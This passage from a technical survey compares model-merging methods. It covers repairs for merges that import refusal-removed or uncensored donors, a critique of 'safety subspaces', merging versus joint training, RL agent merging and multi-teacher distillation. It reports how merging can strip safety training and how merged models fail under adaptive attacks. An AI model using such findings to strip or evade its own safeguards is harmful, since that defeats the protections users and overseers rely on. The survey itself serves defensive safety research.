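| Donor | Overlap with S | Plain merge (%) | SubSafe-Merge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second refusal-removed model | 0.32 | 62 | 42 |
| Adapter trained on Alpaca's ordinary instructions | 0.034 | 28 | 29 |
| Model fine-tuned not to refuse | 0.001 | 47 | 45 |

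The last donor gave harmful answers to 63% of requests before merging, yet its overlap is the same as a harmless maths adapter's. Across six public models described as uncensored or abliterated, overlap barely predicted how dangerous a model was. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that testing a donor directly is more sensitive than measuring overlap. Their measure needs no prompts and leads directly to a repair, but a low value is no evidence that a donor is safe.

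### Does safety have its own subspace?

SafeMERGE and SubSafe-Merge both assume that safety occupies identifiable directions in the weights. *LSSF* (2026) makes a similar assumption when it extracts a small safety component and adds it back to a fine-tuned model. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They fine-tuned aligned models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of each update along the strongest directions of the difference between the aligned and raw models' weights.

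Removing those directions reduced both harmfulness and maths skill. If the directions were specific to safety, removing them should have spared the maths. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when the researchers removed random directions, and maths skill fell faster. In a second experiment, they kept only the part of an update along the strongest directions. This made both maths training and harmful training more effective than keeping random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply the directions in which a model's behaviour is most sensitive to change.

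This is a serious objection to how SafeMERGE chooses layers, because SafeMERGE takes its subspace from the same aligned-minus-raw difference. That difference contains everything chat training taught, from formatting answers to following instructions. The objection applies less directly to SubSafe-Merge, whose two reference models differ mainly in refusal. But this narrower subspace is also why SubSafe-Merge missed the donor fine-tuned not to refuse. A narrow estimate of safety leaves out most of the ways safety can fail, and broadening it brings in a lot of ordinary skill. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) takes this entanglement as a reason to separate the two kinds of weight change before fine-tuning starts, which doesn't help someone who has only the finished models.

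Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeTune* that the more targeted a repair is, the more it depends on correctly locating safety behaviour in the model. Farn and colleagues' averaging method doesn't need to locate it, which may be why the method works tolerably well across quite different tasks.

### What each repair needs, and how far the tests go

| Method | Models needed besides the specialist | Data | Settings to choose | Tests |
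|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farn and colleagues' average | The aligned model it came from | Held-out task data | λ | Static |
| MergeAlign | Raw base, aligned sibling | None | None in the basic version | Static |
| SafeMERGE | Raw base, aligned model, safety adapter | 100 to 2,500 safety examples | Threshold, α | Static |
| LED-Merging | Raw base, aligned sibling | Examples for every task, including safety | Share of weights per parent, λ | Static |
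| SubSafe-Merge | Aligned base, refusal-removed version | None | Number of directions, λ | Static and adaptive |

Plain averaging is the obvious first attempt for a model fine-tuned from an aligned one, because whoever did the fine-tuning already has both models. MergeAlign is about as easy for a specialist model built on an unaligned base model, if a well-aligned model built on the same base exists. SafeMERGE takes more preparation, but its safety adapter can be reused across tasks for the same base model.

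The published numbers are a poor basis for ranking the methods because, as Seth and colleagues point out, researchers usually test a repair on their own damaged models, with their own judge and their own versions of the competing methods. SkillSafe-Bench includes one direct comparison, in which SubSafe-Merge and a variant of SafeMERGE performed about equally well on Qwen. This is little evidence about SafeMERGE itself, because the variant deletes the layers whose updates lie inside S, whereas the original repairs layers with low similarity to its subspace and adds a safety adapter to them.

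Static tests are especially unreliable for judging repairs, since Qwen and Gemma models that looked safe on fixed prompts often failed under attack. Even SubSafe-Merge's adaptive results are mixed. On Qwen, its rate was below the base model's in the first adaptive test, but both were 76% in the second. The repair had removed the weakness the donor added but left Qwen's own in place. SafeMERGE and LED-Merging might do better, because their static rates fell below those of the aligned models they started from. It is unknown whether that extra safety would hold against an adaptive attacker, and *LED-Merging* warns that deployment would need further safeguards against such attacks.

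## Merging compared with training on pooled data

Merging may be the only option when the training data is private, but anyone who has all the data can also train jointly on it. In the original TIES experiments, joint training scored 6.7 to 15.3 points higher than merging. The gap is much smaller in newer comparisons with larger language models, and merging scores higher in a few, but some of these comparisons used weak joint training or tests too small to distinguish the two methods.

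### Safety and general skill in six languages

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, wanted a model that was both safe and generally useful in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. They started from Aya 23, an eight-billion-parameter multilingual model that its developer, Cohere, had not optimised for safety. They fine-tuned it on three sets of data:

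- general data only, made from 10,000 ordinary prompts translated into each language
- safety data only, made of adversarial prompts paired with safe answers
- a mixture with one safety example for every five general ones

The model trained on the mixture was the joint-training case, and the merges combined the general-only model with the safety-only model. The researchers ran the comparison twice, once with supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and once with direct preference optimisation (DPO), where it learns from ranked pairs of answers.

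GPT-4 judged the results. In the table, "harm" is the percentage change in harmful answers compared with Aya 23, so a more negative number means a safer model. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to Aya 23's on ordinary prompts.

| Model | Harm, supervised | Win rate, supervised | Harm, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | −41.4 | 70.0 | −39.2 | 70.7 |
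| Mixture | −56.6 | 67.4 | −54.7 | 71.0 |
| Safety data only | −64.4 | 64.8 | −68.2 | 75.0 |
| Averaging | −49.1 | 76.0 | −48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP | −58.2 | 72.6 | −57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES | −45.2 | 74.9 | −65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE-TIES | −56.1 | 70.0 | −55.9 | 78.5 |

SLERP beat the mixture on both measures in both rounds, and DARE-TIES did so only after DPO. The other five merges were worse than the mixture on at least one measure. Averaging scored higher than the mixture on general skill but lower on safety in both rounds. TIES produced the least safe merge after supervised fine-tuning and the safest after DPO, but the latter also had the lowest win rate in the table. TIES favours larger weight changes, so perhaps the safety model's changes were larger only after DPO. Comparing the lengths of the task vectors would test this.

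SLERP's lead over averaging is more likely to come from its varying blend ratio than from its geometry. The researchers let SLERP's blend of the two parent models vary through the network, but used one ratio throughout for averaging. The two methods are otherwise nearly the same calculation for closely related models.

### A low bar for merging

The paper concludes that merging outperforms mixing, but it compared the merges with a weak mixture. The researchers tried several merge coefficients but only one real mixing ratio. After DPO, the model trained on safety data alone beat the mixture on both measures. No merge was safer than that model, and only SLERP and DARE-TIES had a higher win rate, by 3 to 3.5 points. A mixture with more safety data might well have matched the merges. The comparison also varied the emphasis on safety as well as the method, because an equal merge gives the safety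 model half the weight, while safety examples made up only about a sixth of the mixture.

The paper also reports that averaging with a weight of just 0.3 on the safety model reduced harm more than the mixture did. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where averaging reduced harm less than the mixture in both rounds.

Averaging over languages also conceals differences between them. In English, every merge reduced harm less than the mixture did in both rounds. After supervised fine-tuning, SLERP's higher average safety came entirely from Hindi, where it cut harmful answers by 65.1%, compared with 47.3% for the mixture. Across the other five languages, the mixture did slightly better, cutting harmful answers by 57.9%, compared with 56.8% for SLERP.

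A second experiment in the same paper is a fairer test, because merging and pooled training used the same proportion of safety data. Aakanksha and colleagues trained one model per language, each on its own mixture of safety and general data, and merged all six with TIES. Compared with a single model trained on all six languages, the merged model reduced harm by up to 6.6 points more and raised the win rate by up to 3.8 points. Merging only the English, French and Spanish models did better than merging all six, by about 2 points on harm and 6 on the win rate, so adding languages caused some interference.

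Running DPO on a SLERP merge of the two supervised models cut harmful answers by 61.2%, compared with 57.8% for running DPO on each parent before merging. But the win rate was lower when DPO came after merging, at 74.0% compared with 78.0%.

### Better mixtures against more merging methods

A different group, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), later published a broader comparison under the same main title, *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They tested 12 existing merging methods and three ways of choosing a data mixture. They applied DPO to two aligned chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, using ten datasets that rewarded helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or some combination of these. Their overall score averages the relative improvement in the three qualities.

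The method of mixing the data mattered a lot. On Llama, a mixture based on simple rules improved the score by 3.9%, while Hummer, a method that filters out conflicting examples, improved it by 10.2%. Hummer beat nine of the 12 merging methods on Llama, including plain averaging (7.4%) and TIES (0.5%), and nine of the 12 on Mistral, though its gain there was only 1.5%. The best existing merging method, TSV-Merge, gained 13.0% on Llama and 2.5% on Mistral, and the paper's own variant of it gained 15.0% and 3.4%.

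On Llama, though, TSV-Merge's lead in harmlessness came from OR-Bench, which tests whether a model answers harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and not from handling harmful requests better. The harmlessness score averages OR-Bench and SaladBench, a safety test.

| Llama 3 model | SaladBench | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 91.2 | 27.0 |
| Hummer mixture | 92.1 | 50.1 |
| TSV-Merge | 89.4 | 67.8 |

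The merged model refused far fewer harmless prompts than the original but was slightly less safe. But on Mistral, TSV-Merge scored higher than Hummer on both tests, so neither approach was consistently safer.

### Why reinforcement learning makes merging more attractive

Pooling data for supervised training mostly means combining files. Reinforcement learning is less convenient because the model learns from scored attempts at tasks, so joint training requires running every task's environment and scoring system together.

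Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, consider training on pooled data impractical for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools. They cite UI-TARS2, whose developers trained specialised agents in separate environments and then merged them. They also argue that existing merging methods don't suit agents trained with reinforcement learning, because this training changes relatively few weights, and the number it changes varies widely between agents.

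Their evidence comes from three public agents built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than 0.00001.

| Agent | Weights changed (%) | Share of those that no other agent changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Tool use | 46.2 | 40.8 |
| Long-context memory | 54.3 | 47.5 |

If only one of three agents changed a weight, averaging cuts that change to a third of its size. Yuan and colleagues call this signal dilution. To test its effect, they added only the changes unique to one agent to the base model. That agent's own skill improved and the other skills declined very little. When they cut the same changes to a third of their size, the agent's skill dropped sharply.

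### How RAM merges agents

Their method, Reinforced Agent Merging (RAM), treats each weight according to how many agents changed it:

1. If no agent changed the weight, keep the base value.
2. If one agent changed it, keep that change at full size.
3. If several agents changed it, average their changes.

A variant called RAM+ also enlarges the unique changes, to make up for what averaging takes from the shared ones. Suppose that an agent's shared changes contribute C_shared to its skill and its unique changes contribute C_unique, and that averaging removes a fraction r of the shared part. To keep the total the same, the factor λ on the unique changes must satisfy

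(1 − r)C_shared + λC_unique = C_shared + C_unique,

which gives

λ = 1 + r × C_shared/C_unique.

RAM+ replaces the unknown ratio of contributions with ρ, the number of shared changes divided by the number of unique ones. It sets r to 0.1 and caps ρ at 2. The factors for the three agents are about 1.20 for coding, 1.15 for tool use and 1.11 for memory. Using counts assumes that all changed weights matter about equally. This is doubtful, because resetting the smallest 80% of the changes did little harm in the TIES experiments.

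The next table averages the four scores that the paper reports in each field.

| Model | Coding | Tool use | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Coding agent | 40.7 | 52.3 | 55.0 |
| Tool-use agent | 35.5 | 73.6 | 53.3 |
| Memory agent | 40.8 | 53.6 | 78.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 |
| TIES | 41.5 | 62.4 | 76.2 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
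| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 |

RAM+ slightly outperformed each specialist in its own field. The methods differed most in tool use, where task arithmetic and TIES scored more than 11 points below the specialist. The coding results are weak evidence about dilution, because 94% of the coding agent's changes were shared and the memory agent coded as well as the coding agent.

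Signal dilution explains only part of these differences. TIES doesn't dilute a change unique to one model if it survives trimming, so its poor tool-use score must come from the trimming, the sign vote or the merge coefficient. DARE doesn't alter the expected change, yet adding it to task arithmetic raised the tool-use score by 12 points. This suggests that settings such as the coefficient explain some of the gaps between methods.

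RAM+'s lead over RAM is also less certain than RAM's lead over the older methods. The researchers compared five values of r on the same tests, and r = 0.1 scored best, although all five beat every older method on average. Some tests are very small. On one tool-use test, RAM+ scored 70.83% and the specialist 58.33%, but every score on that test is a multiple of 1/24, so the gap is probably three questions.

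RAM also did well on Llama-3.2-3B agents, losing 2.5 to 3.7 points on a leniently scored instruction-following test, while TIES lost 11 to 13. But Yuan and colleagues didn't compare any of their merges with a jointly trained agent, so their results don't show how much performance a developer loses by merging instead of training jointly.

### How much of the sparsity comes from rounding

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) also reports sparse changes from reinforcement learning, which left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged across a range of models. Supervised fine-tuning typically left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged.

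Part of the reason is how computers store the weights. Developers commonly use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before its stored value changes, while a typical update at a learning rate of 0.000003 is more than ten times smaller. Training software often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, where small updates can accumulate until they are large enough to change the BF16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured both copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Less than 1% of the BF16 weights changed at each synchronisation, compared with 99.46% of the 32-bit weights.

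Reinforcement learning may change nearly all of a model's weights slightly, with rounding hiding most of the changes, rather than pick out a small set that holds the skill. The three agents came from different groups, with different algorithms, data and budgets, so the coding agent's low figure of 3.2% could reflect a lower learning rate or shorter training as much as anything about coding. RAM can still use the zeros in the released files, whatever caused them.

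### Two AppWorld agents and a jointly trained one

In July 2026, McClendon compared merging with joint training on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several simulated apps. Hidden tests check whether the agent did each task correctly. McClendon trained three LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B with the same recipe, one on easy tasks, one on medium tasks and one on both.

During training, the agent attempts each task six times. The reward R is the share of hidden tests that an attempt passes, and the training signal compares each attempt with the other five:

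advantage_i = R_i − (mean reward of the other five attempts)

If one attempt passes every test and the others pass half, the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.5 and the others −0.1. Training then makes the successful attempt's actions more likely and the others' slightly less so.

McClendon merged the two specialists with TIES and with RAM+. McClendon used each agent's checkpoint with the highest training reward, which came after five rounds for each specialist and nine for the joint agent. The two specialists therefore had ten rounds of training in total, about as many as the joint agent.

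The table gives the number of tasks each agent completed, calculated from the published percentages. Partial credit is the average share of hidden tests passed.

| Agent | Easy (of 57) | Medium (of 48) | Hard (of 63) | All completed (%) | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9 | 1 | 1 | 6.6 | not reported |
| Easy-task specialist | 18 | 2 | 1 | 12.5 | 0.379 |
| Medium-task specialist | 17 | 5 | 1 | 13.7 | 0.523 |
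| TIES merge | 20 | 4 | 0 | 14.3 | 0.446 |
| RAM+ merge | 21 | 5 | 0 | 15.5 | 0.459 |
| Joint training | 21 | 5 | 1 | 16.1 | 0.539 |

The five trained agents didn't differ significantly in the number of tasks they completed, and the joint agent completed only one more than the RAM+ merge. But the joint agent earned significantly more partial credit than both merges, with p-values of 0.005 and 0.001. The two merges didn't differ significantly on either measure.

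### Why TIES and RAM behaved like averaging

The specialists' task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10 depending on training time. If the two vectors are equally long, adding the second moves the model only 6% to 10% further in the direction of the first.

McClendon checked that this small overlap was real. Two random adapters of the same shape had a cosine below 0.0001, while task vectors from the same agent at two points in training had a cosine of about 0.8. The cosine between the specialists also rose with training, from 0.002 after the first round to 0.103 after the ninth. The agents had evidently learned something in common, but little of it showed in the direction of their weight changes.

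Even so, the two specialists had changed many of the same weights, because LoRA produces a dense change in every matrix it adapts and both had adapted the same matrices. About 65% of their changed weights overlapped, and the two changes had the same sign in 51.9% of those weights, which is close to chance.

RAM uses overlap as a sign of shared learning, so it averages the changes to these weights. But most of the changes point in unrelated directions, so averaging halves changes that probably serve only one of the skills, which is the dilution that RAM should prevent. With a 65% overlap, the factor on the remaining changes is about

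1 + 0.1 × 65/35 = 1.19,

which can't make much difference. RAM might do better with fully fine-tuned agents, whose changes are often sparser.

TIES also has little basis for favouring one specialist over the other when their weight-change vectors are unrelated and similar in length. It settles each sign conflict in favour of the larger change, and either specialist's change is almost equally likely to be larger. Each specialist therefore has about half of the influence, as in a plain average.

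The resulting weight change still differs from a plain average. If the entries of two equally long vectors were independent and normally distributed, and TIES trimmed nothing, its result would be about 1.1 times as long as either vector, compared with 0.71 times for a plain average. McClendon didn't test a plain average of the specialists, so the claim that the methods reduce to averaging is based on the geometry and the merged agents' scores.

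Merging earlier checkpoints wouldn't have helped either. The cosine similarity between the specialists was lower early in training, but only because at least one of them had learned very little by then.

### How much weight the tie can bear

A test on 168 tasks can miss large differences. The joint agent and the RAM+ merge had different outcomes on 27 tasks, and the joint agent won 14 of them. It would have had to win 20 of the 27 to be significantly better at the usual 5% level, a lead of 13 tasks, or 7.7 points. The joint agent's whole gain over the base model was only 9.5 points. The result is therefore compatible with merging being as good as joint training or noticeably worse.

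Partial credit is a more sensitive measure than the number of completed tasks, and it favours joint training. McClendon warns against reading much into this, partly because the medium-task specialist beats the merges on partial credit but completes fewer tasks. However, it completes only one and three fewer tasks than the merges, which is well within chance. Both measures favour the joint agent over the merges. It seems more likely that merging did reduce performance, and that counting only completed tasks was too coarse to detect it.

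The merges' partial credit of 0.446 and 0.459 is almost exactly the average of their parents' scores, 0.451. McClendon found the same pattern task by task, with both merges closer to the parents' average than to the better parent. The joint agent scored about as well as the medium-task specialist, though it didn't reach the 0.581 that someone could get by picking the better specialist for every task. (The paper's text says that both specialists beat the merges on this measure, but its own table shows the easy-task specialist well below them.)

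McClendon trained each agent only once. The p-values account for the choice of test tasks but not for random variation in training, so a second joint run might have scored higher or lower. Success on individual tasks also seems sensitive to small differences between agents. The joint agent and the RAM+ merge had only 13 completed tasks in common, and the two merges had only 14, even though they came from the same parents.

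The agents were barely specialized. The easy-task agent completed 18 easy tasks and the medium-task agent completed 17, so merging them was closer to making a model soup than to combining separate skills. All the agents failed nearly every hard task. The study didn't measure safety, so an agent that completes as many tasks after merging might still be more willing to carry out a harmful request.

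### A larger comparison across five fields

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) avoids some of these weaknesses by using more distinct skills and stronger models. It fine-tunes Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples, then uses reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in maths, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. It also trains a joint model on the same five sets of tasks. The table shows averages over nine benchmarks, with those in the first and last rows calculated from the individual scores.

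| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.0 |
| Plain average of the specialists | 53.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.2 |
| TIES | 61.0 |
| Joint training | 61.2 |

TIES and joint training again scored about the same, this time with models that had clearly learned different things. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, the maths specialist scored 77.7% and the coding specialist 61.6%, while TIES and joint training both reached about 81%. Combining two skills sometimes helped only one of them. Merging just the maths and coding specialists raised the AIME score from 77.7% to 80.3% but lowered the score on one set of coding problems from 65.0% to 60.4%.

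Unlike in AppWorld, the merging method mattered. Plain averaging keeps only a fifth of each specialist's change, and it lost more than half of the gain from reinforcement learning. Task arithmetic came within a point of TIES even though, like averaging, it does not resolve sign conflicts. The size of the merged change therefore seems to have mattered much more than resolving those conflicts.

Merging also used more compute to reach the tie. Training the five specialists took about 15,800 GPU hours and joint training about 10,100, or 64% as much. (The paper's figure of 58.3% includes a later distillation step on the merging side.) When both sides had the same total number of training steps, joint training scored 4.15 points higher on average. The extra compute matters less to someone who already has the specialists, and separate training still avoids running every environment at once.

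The jointly trained model did much worse than the merged model when each was asked to read its own reasoning and judge whether its answer was correct. The merged model scored 82.3 on average, close to the 83.3 from before reinforcement learning, while the joint model scored 58.1. The gap was widest on instruction following, where the merged model scored 79.1 and the joint model 27.5. Each model judged its own answers, so the models weren't all judging the same material, but a gap this large would matter to a developer who relies on a model to check its own work.

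## Merging compared with distillation from several teachers

A developer can also combine several specialist models by distillation, in which each specialist teaches its own field to a single student model. This takes more work than merging but avoids adding task vectors together. *ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on an agent that had learned four skills one after another.

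### Four training stages and what the agent forgot

The researchers started from the raw pretrained model Qwen3-8B-Base and trained it in four stages:

1. Maths: competition-style problems.
2. Search: factual questions, answered with the help of a search engine over Wikipedia.
3. E-commerce: conversations with simulated retail customers, using up to fifteen tools.
4. Instruction following: requests with explicit constraints that a program can check.

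All four stages used reinforcement learning. For search and e-commerce, the agent first imitated successful examples, because the raw model couldn't call tools. The table gives percentage scores on one test per skill.

| Checkpoint | AIME 2026 (maths) | Natural Questions (search) | τ³-Bench retail | IF-Eval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.46 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| After maths | 25.83 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
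| After search | 23.33 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| After e-commerce | 6.04 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| After instruction following | 10.21 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

The e-commerce stage caused most of the decline, cutting the maths score from 23.33 to 6.04, slightly below the base model's, and the search score from 45.2 to 14.6. The instruction stage then raised the search score to 33.5 without any search training, so the weights probably still held much of that skill.

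Wang and colleagues also gave the later checkpoints the maths checkpoint's AIME solutions and recorded where each would have produced a different next token. They report that the search checkpoint differed at about 1.4% of positions and the e-commerce checkpoint at about 1.9%. Yet maths performance held up after the search stage but collapsed after the e-commerce stage, so the number of changed tokens poorly predicts whether a skill survives. Most changes came where the maths checkpoint had been uncertain, and one bad choice at such a point can ruin a long solution.

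### Three ways to recover the lost skills

In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student learns from its own attempts:

1. The student receives a prompt from one of the four fields and writes an answer, using tools if necessary.
2. The teacher for that field reads the answer and, at every position, gives its own probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

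The usual objective is to minimise the reverse KL divergence, summed over the tokens of the student's answers:

L = average of Σ_t D(π_student(·|h_t) ‖ π_teacher(·|h_t)), where D(p ‖ q) = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)).

Here h_t is the text before token t, and v runs over the vocabulary. "Reverse" means that the student's distribution comes first. This order penalises the student heavily for producing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, but only mildly for giving a low probability to one of the teacher's likely options. Suppose the teacher gives two search queries a probability of 0.5 each, and the student gives them 0.99 and 0.01. The reverse divergence is 0.64, while the forward divergence, with the teacher first, is 1.61.

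When Wang and colleagues distilled search into the e-commerce checkpoint with reverse KL alone, training collapsed. Every answer ran to the length limit, and the test score fell to zero. They attribute this to reverse KL making the student commit to a single option at decision points, so they added a forward KL term wherever the teacher is uncertain, which stabilised training. But they also found that the teacher gave very low probabilities to the student's end-of-answer tokens. The collapse may therefore be due as much to a mismatch in when the two models end their answers as to the student's loss of variety.

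Fine-tuning on specialist outputs instead trains the student on fixed text. The researchers separately trained four experts from the base model, had them answer their own training prompts, and kept about 559,000 correct and well-formed answers. They then trained the student, the final checkpoint of the sequence, to imitate these answers. The student doesn't need the experts during training, but it never gets feedback on its own mistakes.

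For merging, they averaged the four checkpoints from the ends of the stages, with equal weights.

### What each method recovered

The next table shows the results on the same four tests. The top row gives each independent expert's score in its own field. The last row gives the results for routed adapters, the method the paper proposes.

| Model | Maths | Search | Retail | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
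| Independent experts | 25.83 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |
| Final sequential checkpoint | 10.21 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| With on-policy distillation | 21.25 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| With fine-tuning on expert outputs | 22.29 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Merge of the four checkpoints | 14.79 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Routed adapters | 21.04 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

On-policy distillation recovered most of the lost maths and search ability and did little harm to the other skills. It scored 44.7 averaged over the four tests, compared with 39.5 for the untreated checkpoint. Fine-tuning averaged 36.6 and merging 35.0, both worse than the untreated checkpoint.

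Tests outside the training tasks gave similar results. They covered science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), search questions that need one or several steps, two other customer-service settings and a different instruction test.

| Model | GPQA | MMLU | One-step search | Multi-step search | Telecom | Mock service | IF-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final sequential checkpoint | 37.9 | 79.5 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 45.9 | 62.5 | 30.8 |
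| On-policy distillation | 40.1 | 79.2 | 53.7 | 32.8 | 45.9 | 66.3 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.7 | 78.9 | 55.6 | 38.0 | 21.7 | 65.0 | 19.7 |
| Merging | 41.8 | 80.3 | 51.0 | 36.2 | 16.5 | 27.5 | 20.0 |
| Routed adapters | 42.4 | 79.9 | 57.7 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 66.7 | 29.1 |

The merged model did well on knowledge and search, but it lost most of its ability to deal with customers.

The fine-tuned student's score fell from 84.8 to 53.6, even though its training data included about 226,000 answers from an instruction expert that scored 86.2. The problem may be with the training recipe rather than the approach. A side experiment with a single search teacher is also hard to trust, because four of its published scores are identical to those of the fine-tuned student.

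Routed adapters avoid the conflict by keeping the skills apart. Wang and colleagues froze the fine-tuned student and used reinforcement learning to train a separate LoRA adapter on top of it for each field. When the agent starts a task, a router chooses an adapter based on the instructions and tools in the agent's context. The routed adapters nearly matched the independent experts in everything except maths. But they also had a further round of reinforcement learning in every environment, which the merged and distilled models didn't, so the result can't be attributed to separation alone. The researchers haven't tested tasks that need two of the skills at once.

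### Why averaging one run's checkpoints is a special case

The merge used checkpoints from a single sequence, and each of them contains all the earlier stages' changes. If d_k is the change made in stage k, the equal average is

θ_merged = θ_0 + d_1 + ¾d_2 + ½d_3 + ¼d_4.

An equal merge of four independently trained parents would instead be θ_0 + ¼(τ_1 + τ_2 + τ_3 + τ_4). The ACLArena merge keeps all of the maths change, but only half of the e-commerce change and a quarter of the instruction change. This is closer to partly undoing the later stages than to combining four specialists. The scores fit this interpretation, since maths and search rose compared with the final checkpoint, while retail and instruction following fell.

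No choice of positive merge coefficients can fix this. The share of d_k in the merge is the sum of the coefficients for stage k and every later stage, so an earlier change has at least as large a share as a later one. The merge therefore can't keep the instruction change and leave out the earlier e-commerce change that damaged maths.

Wang and colleagues tried seven sets of coefficients, now with the base model as a possible fifth parent. Two of these merges contain the first three changes in identical shares (90%, 80% and 70%) and differ only in the instruction change. Raising its share from 10% to 60% had these effects:

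- Instruction following rose from 40.3 to 79.5 and search from 16.3 to 29.1.
- Retail fell from 17.56 to 5.90 and maths from 8.54 to 0.83.

So the instruction change interfered with retail and maths at partial strength, yet the final checkpoint, which has every change in full, scores 29.6 on retail and 10.21 on maths. Each stage learned its change with the earlier changes fully applied, so scaled-down versions may not work well together.

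These figures call for some caution. The equal four-way average appears in both the main results and the coefficient search, but its search score is 39.0 in one and 10.3 in the other. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Merging independently trained parents

Wang and colleagues didn't merge their four independent experts. The closest available comparison of merging with distillation is in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026). They used reinforcement learning to train specialists separately from a shared starting model, then combined them by merging, several kinds of distillation, and joint training. They did this for a mixed set of skills (maths, instruction following and database queries) and a set of three agent tasks (household tasks in a text world, online shopping and database queries).

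They measured recovery, the share of the specialists' total gain that the combined model keeps:

recovery = 100 × Σ(combined model's gain over the base) / Σ(best specialist's gain over the base)

The sums cover all the tests in the specialists' fields. The merging column shows the best result from a search over methods and settings.

| Starting model and skills | Merging | Fine-tuning on outputs | On-policy distillation | Joint training |
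|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed | 86.2 | 94.7 | 96.9 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, agents | 88.3 | 98.3 | 96.8 | 101.9 |
| Ministral-3-3B, mixed | 99.7 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 93.2 |
| Ministral-3-3B, agents | 77.6 | 95.1 | 97.9 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, mixed | 101.8 | 98.6 | 97.8 | 103.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, agents | 86.8 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 102.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, mixed | 98.9 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 102.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, agents | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 100.3 |

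At eight billion parameters, merging was about as good as distillation on both sets. In the smaller models, it did much worse than distillation on the agent tasks, which Xie and colleagues attribute to overlap between the skills. Outside the trained fields, scores fell by an average of 2.7 points with merging, 2.5 with on-policy distillation and 3.6 with fine-tuning. The researchers chose each merge by its score on its worst task, so these totals are less likely to include a merge that failed badly at one skill.

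The contrast with ACLArena could have several causes besides the independent parents. Xie and colleagues tuned the merge settings and started the 8B specialists from an instruction-tuned model. They also trained their specialists only with reinforcement learning, whereas ACLArena's search and e-commerce stages included fine-tuning, which typically moved the weights three to seven times as far. In earlier experiments, large weight changes and raw base models were both associated with bad merges. ACLArena's result is therefore weak evidence against merging independent specialists.

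Xie and colleagues also challenge on-policy distillation's advantage over plain fine-tuning. Changing the learning rate alone shifted fine-tuning's validation score by up to 11.3 points, and discarding the teachers' failed attempts added about 7 points of recovery. When they reran four published comparisons with a better-tuned fine-tuning baseline, distillation's advantage shrank in all four. In the one that combined several specialists, it fell from 5.5 points to 0.5. ACLArena's fine-tuning data was already filtered, so poor filtering can't explain its weak result, but an unsuitable learning rate might.

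### What developers do

Several recent large models rely on distillation from specialists. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes replacing a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. The objective is a weighted sum of reverse KL terms, one per teacher, calculated over the whole vocabulary for stability. The report says this method avoids the performance loss common in weight merging, but presents that as a general observation and not as its own result.

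*Motif 3* (2026) describes the same approach with seven specialists, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes it with twelve. According to Wang and colleagues' survey of other developers' reports, MiMo-V2 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 also use several teachers, and Nemotron's are chosen from the best checkpoints of its earlier training. GLM-5 uses on-policy distillation as a final step to recover abilities lost in earlier stages. Microsoft instead fine-tunes MAI-Thinking-1 on filtered outputs from specialists.

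Cohere went furthest with merging. Cohere (2025), in *Command A*, describes a 111-billion-parameter model that it built from two rounds of experts:

1. Train one general instruction-following model.
2. Fine-tune six experts from it, for code, safety, answering from retrieved documents, maths, languages and long texts.
3. Merge the six by weighted averaging.
4. Train six new experts from the merged model, this time on preferences or automatically checked answers, and merge again.
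5. "Polish" the result with further training on human preferences.

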